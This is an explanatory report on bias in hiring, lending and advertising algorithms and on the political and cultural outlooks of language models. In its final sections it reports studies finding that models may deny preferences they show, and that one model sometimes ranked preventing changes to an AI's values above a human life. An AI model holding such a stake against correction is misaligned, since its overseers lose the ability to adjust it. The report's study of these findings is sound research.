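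By 2015 Amazon had realised that its tool was not rating men and women neutrally for technical jobs. According to Dastin's sources, the tool penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but the sources said this did not rule out other discriminatory ways of sorting people. There were 50,000 terms, so an engineer could hardly have checked every combination.

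Dastin attributes the bias to training on ten years of CVs that came mostly from men. But a male majority alone doesn't explain why the models penalized the word "women's". If the women in the data had done as well as the men, penalizing the word would not have helped a model predict success. Either the women had worse recorded outcomes, or the models rewarded resemblance to the typical past applicant. Dastin doesn't say which outcome the models predicted, so the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

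It is also unclear whether the tool kept anyone from being hired. Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. The sources also said the tool often recommended unqualified people and gave almost random results, so bias against women was not the only reason Amazon gave up on it. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Later writers sometimes present the case with more certainty. For example, Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, cite Dastin's report and write that the algorithm "systematically disadvantaged women". Dastin's report is good evidence of what Amazon's engineers found, but it gives no figures for the size of the penalty or the number of women affected.

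### Machine learning in US mortgage lending

Much better data exist for mortgages. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2022) examined who gains and who loses when lenders replace an older statistical model with machine learning. The study linked application records, which include race, to the repayment histories of 9.4 million US mortgages from 2009 to 2013. The models predicted default, defined as falling at least 90 days behind within three years.

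The older model was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the insurer's, with separate weights for bands of income, credit score and loan size relative to the home's value. The new one was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and can capture combinations of inputs that the formula misses. Neither model had race as an input. The researchers trained both on 70% of the loans and tested them on the rest. The forest did about 14% better on one standard measure of fit.

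To see how this would affect borrowers, they simulated competing lenders who charge each borrower the rate at which the loan breaks even and reject the borrower if no rate would make it break even. The table shows rates in percentage points above or below the market average at the time.

| Borrowers | Accepted, older model | Accepted, random forest | Relative rate, older model | Relative rate, random forest |
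|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 |

Acceptance rose in every group, with the largest increase among Black borrowers. But the gap in average rates between Black and White non-Hispanic borrowers grew from 0.105 to 0.150 points. Rates also varied more within each group, especially among Black borrowers. These results come from a simulation, and actual lenders may have more power over prices than the simulated ones.

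The forest could have widened the gap in two ways. Suppose group B makes up half the borrowers with very low or very high values of some input, and a tenth of those in the middle. A straight-line formula cannot predict more defaults at both ends than in the middle, but a forest can. It might predict 3% at the ends and 2.2% in the middle because extreme values are riskier for everyone. Fuster and colleagues call this flexibility. Or the input might not affect defaults at all, and 2% of group A and 4% of group B default whatever its value. The average would again be 3% at the ends (half of each group) and 2.2% in the middle (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4%). The model then uses the input only to infer the borrower's group, which they call triangulation.

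The predictions are the same under each explanation, so they can't show which one is right. Fuster and colleagues therefore added race to the older model's inputs. If the forest's advantage came from reconstructing race, the older model should then have gained much of that advantage. Its AUC for default rose only from 0.8569 to 0.8573, while the forest reached 0.8634 without race and 0.8641 with it. They calculated that race accounted for about 6% of the total improvement if they added it before switching to the forest, and 9% if they added it afterwards. On other measures of accuracy, race's share ranged from 2% to 23%.

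This is good evidence that the forest predicted better mainly because it was flexible, but weaker evidence about the gap in interest rates, because the calculation divides up accuracy across all borrowers. Reconstructing race could add little to average accuracy and still change the prices a minority of borrowers pay. The forest was also somewhat better than the older model at predicting which borrowers were Black or Hispanic, with an AUC of 0.753 against 0.749, so some triangulation was possible.

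If flexibility is the main cause, removing proxies for race would leave most of the change in place. The lender would have to ask whether a more accurate prediction justifies charging one group more, which is a question about disparate impact.

### When a predictive proxy may be legitimate

Almost every useful input in lending differs between groups. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, points out that criteria relevant to a decision can also be reliable proxies for a protected trait. Income is one example. A bank that ignored everything correlated with race would know very little about whether its customers could repay, and might lend to people who then default.

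One way to separate legitimate from illegitimate inputs is to ask whether an input predicts the target for any reason other than its link with the group. Sharma reports that under the US Federal Reserve's definition, an input is a proxy only if its predictive power comes entirely from that link. Suppose 5% of group A and 10% of group B default wherever they live, and group A makes up 80% of borrowers in district X but 20% of those outside. Then 6% of borrowers in the district default, compared with 9% outside. The district is a proxy by this definition because it makes no difference to default rates within each group. If 5% of both groups defaulted inside the district and 10% outside, the district would predict default within each group and would not be a proxy.

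A variable is harder to classify when it predicts default partly through group membership and partly on its own. Suppose the default rate is one point higher outside the district than inside it for each group, at 6% rather than 5% for group A and 11% rather than 10% for group B. Across all borrowers, 6% default inside the district and 10% outside. The district itself accounts for only one of those four points, but that is enough to keep it from counting as a proxy under the definition, which covers only variables that predict default solely through group membership. A company could instead estimate the district's effect within groups and limit the model to that effect. This method also needs a reliable record of default, because a biased target can make a proxy look relevant.

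Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, proposes a test that doesn't depend on the target. For each value or range of an input, it divides the share of a group that has it by the share of everyone else who has it. The input is flagged if any of these ratios reaches a chosen threshold. The test uses the highest ratio because an average can hide a value that strongly indicates group membership. In one simulation, an input had a correlation of only 0.02 with group membership, even though a small set of its values was highly revealing.

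If π is the group's share of the population, a ratio of B means that the group makes up the following share of the people with that value:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

The threshold T adjusts for the size of the group. A fixed rule might flag an input only when 95% of the people with some value belong to one group. That rule would require a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

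For district X the ratio is 80 / 20 = 4. Sharma uses a threshold of 19 for illustration in the simulations and 3 for census data, so the district would pass the first and fail the second. The result therefore depends on a threshold that the company sets, and an input that passes can still produce a selection-rate ratio of 0.67. Sharma suggests using inputs the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, as reference points. That would make the test consistent with current practice, but it relies on current practice being acceptable.

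A company may be able to adjust a revealing input instead of deleting it. The length of a credit history helps to predict repayment but also reveals age, and Sharma suggests trimming the values so that they no longer reveal it. The paper extends this idea by using a second model to make the adjustment. In Californian census data, having no high-school diploma was a proxy for one racial category. Deleting education lowered the AUC of an income model from 0.896 to 0.887, while several adjusted versions of education kept between 51% and 89% of what it had contributed. However, the test examines one input at a time, so the three clues described earlier would each pass at a level of 19, although together they have a ratio of 64.

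Cofone and Strandburg argue that strong disparities in error rates between groups should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company can rebut by justifying the pattern. This would have caught the lender with the "good payer" flag. That lender selected applicants from both groups at the same rate but rejected three times as many reliable borrowers in group B as in group A. As in hiring, though, nobody learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

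Until September 2017, Earnest's model for scoring student-loan refinancing applications included the average default rate of the applicant's college. It could therefore mark down someone with a good income and a clean credit record because other former students of that college had failed to repay. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest's staff had chosen the inputs and weights on the hypothesis that they would predict default, and the office alleged that the company never tested the model for disparate impact. To defend using the college's default rate, a lender would need to show that it still predicts repayment among applicants of the same race with similar finances, and that no alternative would predict repayment nearly as well with less harm. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and stop using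 the variable, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

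## How advert delivery, feedback and shared software add bias after launch

A company can test a model before launch, find no penalty for any group, and still get unequal results once the model is in use. An advertising platform may show a job advert mainly to men because men are slightly more likely to click on it. An employer may never discover that it turned away good applicants, because it only sees the work of the people it hired. If many employers buy the same software, it can make the same mistake about an applicant at each of them.

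### How an auction magnifies a small difference

An employer who advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, a budget and the content of the advert. Facebook's owner, Meta, then decides which members of that audience see it. Whenever there is space to show a user an advert, the platform holds an auction among the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advert's value in the auction:

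total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click.

Suppose a garage advertises for a mechanic and bids $2 per click. The platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women would click. Ignoring the quality score, the advert is worth 6 cents when shown to a man and 4 cents when shown to a woman. If the best rival advert is worth 5 cents for everybody, the garage wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. Only men see the advert, even though the garage excluded nobody and the predictions may be perfectly accurate. If everyone in an audience with equal numbers of men and women had seen it, women would have supplied 40% of the clicks.

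Competition from other adverts can also skew the audience. If the platform predicted a click rate of 2.5% for both sexes, the advert would be worth 5 cents for everyone. It would still reach only men if the most valuable rival advert was worth 4 cents for men and 6 cents for women.

### The 2019 experiments on Facebook

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, found evidence of both effects. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of adverts, which Facebook showed millions of times. The audience for identical adverts was over 55% men at very low budgets but under 45% men at high ones, which suggests that women cost more to reach.

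They also advertised eleven kinds of job, using five different photographs for each. They ran all the adverts at the same time for 24 hours, with the same target audience and bidding strategy, and told Facebook to maximise clicks. The adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% White, while those for janitors reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

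Rival bids can't explain the differences between jobs, because the adverts faced the same competition for the same people. Either users were reacting differently to the adverts or the platform was predicting that they would. To find out which, Ali and colleagues ran adverts for bodybuilding and cosmetics. The audiences were skewed from the start, before users responded. After six and a half hours, the researchers swapped the pictures in the two adverts. The proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although click rates had not changed significantly.

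The researchers then made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When the adverts targeted all US users, men made up about 60% of the people reached by those with hidden "masculine" pictures and about 45% of those reached by adverts with hidden "feminine" ones. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

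This is strong evidence about the cause. However, the researchers tested only their own adverts, so the experiments don't show how unevenly Facebook delivered job adverts in general.

### Later audits and rulings on job adverts

Facebook agreed in a US settlement to stop advertisers from choosing an audience by age or sex for job, housing and credit adverts, but the platform still chooses who sees each advert. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness paid to run adverts for real vacancies on Facebook in several countries. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men saw 90.9% of the adverts for stereotypically male jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for stereotypically female jobs such as preschool teacher. A higher price for reaching women could not produce both results, since it would push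 every advert towards men.

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated by sex when it showed job adverts to Dutch users. The institute found that the figures created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. It also found that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

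The job adverts had neutral pictures and wording, according to Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the women's rights organisation that brought the complaint with Global Witness (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 2026). Bannor said Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses sex among other data. Global Witness had also found differences by age, but the institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

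France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect sex discrimination in a ruling of 10 October 2025 and gave Meta three months to respond with measures to address it. Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

### What Meta's own correction achieves

Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing adverts, Meta built a system to even out an advert's audience. It later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts. While an advert runs, the system compares each group's share of the advert's showings with the share expected from the eligible audience, then raises or lowers bids to bring the two closer together.

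The settlement measures the remaining gap as half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's expected and actual shares of the audience. If the expected audience is 50% men and 50% women and the actual audience is 40% men and 60% women, the gap is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 percentage points. Among housing adverts shown at least 1,000 times, Meta had to keep the gap within 10 points by sex for 91.7% and by estimated race for 81%.

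Imana and colleagues tested Meta's correction system by running the same advert with and without it. Meta requires advertisers to label housing adverts, and the label turns the system on, so the researchers used adverts for other things and labelled one copy of each as housing. In all 18 comparisons by race, the gap was above 10 points without the system and below 10 with it.

The correction was much weaker under the employment label than under the housing label, for which Meta had legally binding targets. An advert for a hair product reached an audience that was 60–65% Black without a label, 43–44% Black when labelled as housing, and 55–60% Black when labelled as employment. The researchers estimated the expected share at 42%, so the employment version was still 13 to 18 percentage points above it. They used only three audiences and didn't advertise a real vacancy, so the experiment can't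 show how large the gap is for actual job adverts.

Across all 36 paired tests, adverts with Meta's correction for uneven audiences reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of the six hair-product comparisons, both groups saw less of the advert. The settlement measures gaps by showings instead of people, so a platform could show an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman and report no gap. When Imana and colleagues split the budget between groups, they reached more people in every group, at a lower cost than with Meta's system. The Justice Department said court oversight of the housing correction would run until 27 June 2026.

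### Why mistaken rejections go uncorrected

After launch, many companies retrain their models on new results. An employer gets results only for the people it hires, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the insurer in each hiring round. As before, 10% of the men and 40% of the women have an employment gap, so 50 applicants have a gap and 150 don't. This time, 60% of applicants would earn a good rating, whether or not they have a gap. But only ten past employees had a gap, and by chance only four of them earned good ratings. The model therefore predicts that applicants with a gap have a 40% chance of earning a good rating, and the insurer hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%.

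| | No employment gap | Employment gap |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in each round | 150 | 50 |
| Would earn a good rating | 90 | 30 |
| Prediction in round one | 60% | 40% |
| Hired in round one | 150 | 0 |
| New ratings | 90 good, 60 not | None |
| Prediction in round two | 60% | 40% |
| Hired in round two | 150 | 0 |

After round one, the insurer checks its model and finds that the prediction of 60% was correct. It has learned nothing about people with a gap, so it rejects them again. Over two rounds, it rejects 60 people who would have done well, 48 of them women. The selection-rate ratio is 60 / 90 = 0.67 in both rounds.

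The opposite mistake would correct itself. If six of the ten past employees had earned good ratings but the true rate was 40%, the insurer would hire all 50 applicants with a gap, and about 20 would do well. Its records would then show 26 good ratings out of 60, or 43%, and it would stop hiring applicants with a gap. Retraining corrects overestimates of a group much more readily than underestimates.

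The insurer could find its mistake by hiring ten randomly chosen people with a gap in round one. On average six would do well, which would raise the record to ten out of 20 and the prediction to the 50% threshold. Ten is a small sample, so the insurer might need to repeat the trial. It would also have to hire some people its model had scored below the threshold.

Advertising platforms have a similar problem, because a woman who never sees the mechanic's job cannot click on it. MediaLaws notes that learning from clicks can reinforce stereotypes. The experiments on Facebook found a skew from the first hours of a campaign, but they were too short to show whether clicks made the skew worse.

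### When employers share software

The insurer might learn about the people it rejected if other employers hire them, but this is less likely if those employers use the same model. Suppose ten employers each reject half of the same pool of applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If they use the same model and the same information, the chance is 50%. Applicants get five rejections on average in either case, but with a shared model half of them get ten and the other half get none.

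Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar software "algorithmic monoculture". Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied it using records from the vendor pymetrics, covering 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, the vendor trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random profiles in its database. Only 42 of the 555 models served more than one employer, but 12 of the games are the same for every position, and the vendor reuses an applicant's results from them for 330 days.

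Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations from the models, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Employers seldom consider applicants without a recommendation, so the study counts the lack of one as a rejection. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If the decisions were independent, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four positions and 0.02% from all ten. These figures are rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but the study's own calculation allowed for that and still found more people rejected from every position they applied to than chance would predict.

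Such a pattern could arise even if the models made no mistakes. Ten recruiters who had never met would also tend to reject the same people if some applicants were better suited to most of the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections in that experiment closely matched what would be expected if each company had decided independently. But its designers had made the applications about equally appealing, so the companies had few differences in quality to agree on. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' ability, so they could not tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

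The vendor ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models, which showed what would have happened if they had applied elsewhere. Each person received a recommendation from at least 52 models, but applicants don't know which models would recommend them. In a simulation where people applied more widely to related positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

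A vendor's overall figures can also hide a problem at one employer. Across all positions in the records, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. These disparities appeared even though the vendor tries to remove them from every model it produces. This may be because the applicants differed from those in the vendor's tests, but the study did not establish the cause.

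*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes the idea that shared software shuts people out of work altogether. If ten firms have one vacancy each and all rank the same 20 applicants in the same order, the first firm hires the top person, the second hires the next, and so on until ten people have jobs. Ten people would also get jobs if every firm had its own ranking. On this argument, a shared model affects who is left without a job more than how many are.

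That is a good reply when firms work down a list until they fill their vacancies. It is less convincing when a model has a fixed cut-off, as in the pymetrics study, because an applicant below it stays there even after stronger candidates have found work. And if the shared ranking undervalues one group, members of that group will be near the bottom of every firm's list.

### Software that ranks workers

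Employers can also score current employees using data that build up as they work. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company, alleging that it used AI and keystroke monitoring to target people on medical or parental leave for layoffs (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). They argue that people on leave received lower scores because the systems had less activity to measure (Curl, 2026, *Meta Faces Landmark Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Targeted Disabled Workers for Layoffs*).

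A company that ranked people by total completed tasks would penalise medical and parental leave, even if the system had no data on anyone's sex or state of health. Over six months, someone who completes 20 tasks a month would score 120, while an equally productive colleague who was away for three of those months would score 60. Dividing by the months worked would give both of them 20.

Nobody has yet established that Meta did this. The judge declined to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions", according to *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026). Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026) describes proof as the hard part for workers. They would need to know what the system counted, how it treated days of leave, and whether managers used the scores to choose whom to lay off, but the employer holds those records.

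### Telling these causes from biased training data

A gap between groups may come from prejudice in past decisions, from the way a company uses its model, or from both. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the trained model fixed and changing the conditions around it. If an advert's audience shifts when only the budget changes, biased training data cannot be the whole explanation.

When the predictions differ by sex, a platform can test them by showing a job advert to a random sample of men and women and counting the clicks. If women click more often than the model predicted, the model has underestimated their interest. If the predictions are right, the skew comes from the decision to favour people who are likely to click, and more accurate data would not remove it. Meta could run this test easily, whereas outsiders can't control which people in their chosen audience see an advert.

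To check for feedback, a company can run its first model and each retrained version on the same set of applications. If the gap grows from version to version, the new data are adding to it. A constant gap is harder to interpret. In the insurer's case, the error began with ten unlucky records and persisted because nobody hired the people whose records could have disproved it, so only a trial that hires some applicants the model would reject can expose it.

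To test whether shared software adds to the exclusion of capable applicants, researchers would need to run the same real applicants through models from one vendor and from several unrelated vendors, and measure the applicants' ability independently. If the one vendor's models reject the same capable people much more often than the unrelated models do, the shared software is adding to their exclusion. No single employer could see this in its own records, which would show only its own rejection of each applicant.

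## Political and cultural outlooks in language models

Unlike a model that only scores job applicants, a language model answers questions on almost any subject, so its assumptions can affect how it describes a politician or which shares it recommends. Researchers have measured the political and cultural outlooks of language models in several ways, and their results depend heavily on how they ask the questions.

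### How an outlook enters a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, so the views in that text affect which words the model learns to predict. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) give the example of YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English and so may reflect the ideology of Russian texts more strongly than a model that supports all six official languages of the United Nations.

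Developers call the result of this first stage a base model. In post-training, they shape how it behaves, often by asking people to compare answers and training the model to produce the kind those people prefer. If the raters mark down every answer that takes sides in a border dispute, the model learns to avoid taking sides. The developer chooses the raters and writes their guidelines, so its idea of a good answer affects what the model learns.

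A company can also add standing instructions to the start of every conversation, such as "present both sides of contested issues". It can change them overnight without retraining the model, and users usually can't see them. But instructions don't always work. When Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models conflicting national accounts of historical events in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, the models favoured particular countries' versions, and simple instructions to avoid bias had a limited effect.

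The last influence is the question. Its language and wording can lead the model to draw on different parts of what it learned. Researchers can't tell from a single answer which of these influences produced it, so they have to change one at a time.

### How 19 models described 3,991 people

Buyl and colleagues tested models' political outlooks indirectly, because answers to direct political questions can change with small changes in wording. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They repeated this in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish, wherever the model supported the language.

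The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and labelled each person with political tags, such as support for the European Union. They then averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags. If a model's descriptions of three EU supporters were rated positive, neutral and positive, its score for that tag would be (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.67.

The scores differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation. Answers to questions in English, French and Spanish were nearer the progressive end, while two models built for Arabic speakers, Jais and Silma, were at the conservative nationalist extreme. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists more positively than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, Russian,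 North Korean and Chinese leaders more positively.

Models from the same country differed too. The study's preprint (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's Gemini with xAI's Grok, both answering in English. Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. Among Chinese models, Baidu's was comparatively favourable to China and Russia, while Alibaba's was more favourable to the United States and Europe.

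The study by Buyl and colleagues is good evidence that models differ, but it could not fully test the claim in its title. Each model rated its own descriptions, so a difference between models could come from the descriptions or from the ratings. Region and language also overlap, and the researchers say they did not try to identify the causes of the differences. The contrast between Gemini and Grok does suggest that companies' choices matter, because language cannot explain it. The researchers collected the answers in November and December 2024, and developers have since released successors to all the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results are therefore weak evidence about the outlook of any company's current model.

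### What changes in post-training

Comparing a base model with its finished version can separate the influence of training text from that of post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven pairs of small models, each pair from a different company. They wrote short scenarios about two countries, such as one in which a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down. They asked the models which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles, and kept only the 31 scenarios in which most models' answers to the two questions were consistent.

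The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured China and its opponents almost equally. After post-training, it favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Post-training also moved two of the other three Chinese models towards China and all three Western models away from it.

In six of the seven pairs, the shift matched the developer's home country or region. Seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight, so the pattern across companies is only suggestive. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Its result is much stronger evidence, because its base model showed no preference for China on this test despite being trained mostly on Chinese text.

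Even so, the paper's title claims more than its text supports. A base model may have absorbed associations that a choice between A and B doesn't bring out, and Bladon and Bent accept that they cannot rule this out. The experiment also doesn't show that Alibaba intended the result, since raters who found certain answers more natural could have produced it without being told to favour China.

### The language of the question

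In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of language, topic and model in a single experiment covering 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For each combination, they asked for ten passages in favour of a position, ten against and ten neutral. They then trained software to tell the two sides apart and used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between them. If a model's neutral passages on immigration fell in the middle of the scale in English but closer to the side in favour in Thai, the language would have shifted what the researchers call the model's neutral point.

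The table shows how much of the variation between neutral passages each factor explained, as a share of the total.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Language, including its effect on particular topics | 7.4% |
| Topic | 3.1% |
| Model | 1.4% |
| Differences within one model, language and topic | 88.0% |

Language therefore mattered about five times as much as the choice of model. But no language leaned the same way on every topic, so a company can't correct the problem with one adjustment per language. The last row reflects the wording of the request, because each passage came from a different prompt and the variation remained when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' answers.

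These results seem to conflict with the large differences between models that Buyl and colleagues found. Part of the explanation may be that Amayuelas and colleagues measured neutral passages against each model's own arguments. If everything a model wrote about immigration leaned the same way, including its arguments for and against, the neutral passages could still fall in the middle. The experiment also included no models from Russia or Arab countries. All 11 models received the same translated phrases, so some of the effect could come from the translations.

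### From forced choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models directly which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and swapped the order of the options to estimate how likely a model was to choose one outcome over the other.

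They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce these probabilities. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the standard bell-curve function that turns a number into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 73% of the time. A computer adjusts the utilities until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones. Larger models fitted this formula better. They also rarely went round in circles by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x.

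To compare lives in different countries, the researchers varied the number of people saved. They fitted a curve for each country, with N as the number of lives:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as a given number in another. Suppose the utility curve is 0.5 × ln(N) + 1.15 for country A and 0.5 × ln(N) for country B, where N is the number of lives. One life in A has a utility of 1.15. To reach 1.15 in B, ln(N) has to be 2.3, so N is about 10, and the exchange rate is about ten lives in B to one in A.

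Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o weighted one life in Japan the same as roughly ten in the United States. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It might deny any such preference when asked directly. In a separate test on 150 US policy proposals, most models' preferences were similar to one another and leaned left.

The ten-to-one figure comes from a calculation that magnifies small differences, and nobody observed GPT-4o making such a trade in any real task. In the example above, lowering country A's constant from 1.15 to 0.69 would cut the exchange rate from ten to four, and raising it to 1.61 would increase the rate to 25. The figure also describes a model that has since been superseded.

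Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles drawn from US census data, then retrained the model to match the simulated citizens' choices. This reduced the model's political bias, including in scenarios it had not been trained on. A company that did this would still have to decide whose choices to copy.

### Do forced choices reveal stable preferences?

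A model that has to answer "A" or "B" will state a preference even if it has no stable one. People do this too when a pollster asks about something they have never considered. This weakness of questionnaires matters because a company might buy a model based on its answers and then use it for a quite different task.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models, asking about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, so random answers can't be the whole explanation.

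Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether these preferences affected the models' work. They asked for essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer picked the work done for a preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt urged the model to do well, the judges picked that version 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore do better work, but the promise of a preferred outcome didn't lead them to do it. This is reassuring about models pursuing goals of their own, but less so about a charity using a model to rank aid projects, because ranking them involves the same kind of choice as the questionnaire.

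Models' choices also depend on the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no task. The broad order hardly changed, so saving a life still ranked above receiving money. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings, and the ratio between the utilities of two outcomes was typically 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another.

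When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing changes to an AI's values ranked above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. With no task, it ranked above a death in none of them. Asking a question with no task is therefore also a setting, and in these tests its results often differed from those of other settings more than most did. Trhlik and colleagues did not test GPT-4o and used a simpler kind of exchange rate, so their results neither confirm nor refute the ten-to-one figure. They do show that a single exchange rate cannot describe a model in every use.

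Newer studies try to avoid the problem by deliberately varying the question or by hiding the politics in an ordinary task. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contested issues in the United States, Britain and Australia, using multiple-choice questions and free text. Changing the terms in a question, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants", reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for models with public weights and 4.2% for closed commercial ones.

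In each case, the answer tended to move towards the side that uses the term. Some of that may be reasonable, since the two terms don't mean exactly the same thing. It is harder to defend policy views that change depending on who is asking. When the researchers added a profile saying the user was liberal, the models moved towards liberal positions, and a conservative profile had the opposite effect. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues report that *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (Soares, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shift in a study of 21 models and Brazilian politics.

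Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, tested political outlooks indirectly by asking eight models to translate a recipe into the language of an unnamed "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour". When the request was in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani, all eight models tended to translate into Russian. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more likely than the others to ask which language the user meant. A recipe has an advantage over a questionnaire because it gives the model few clues about which political answer the user wants. But the choice of language is weak evidence of a political position. The study was exploratory and had no statistical tests, and a model may choose Russian because it is common in its training text.

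### When a model gives investment advice

A model's outlook can affect business decisions that don't look political. For example, investors disagree about how much weight to give a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2025) asked ten models questions from two existing surveys of investors, collecting 100 answers to each question from each model. The first three rows of the table compare the models with professional fund managers, and the last two with private investors in the United States.

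| Question | Investors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Financial importance of environmental and social issues (0 to 4) | 2.29 | 2.84 |
| Expected share performance of companies with good records (−2 to +2) | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Expected share performance of companies with poor records (−2 to +2) | −0.70 | −1.22 |
| Expected annual return, whole US market | 7.13% | 6.80% |
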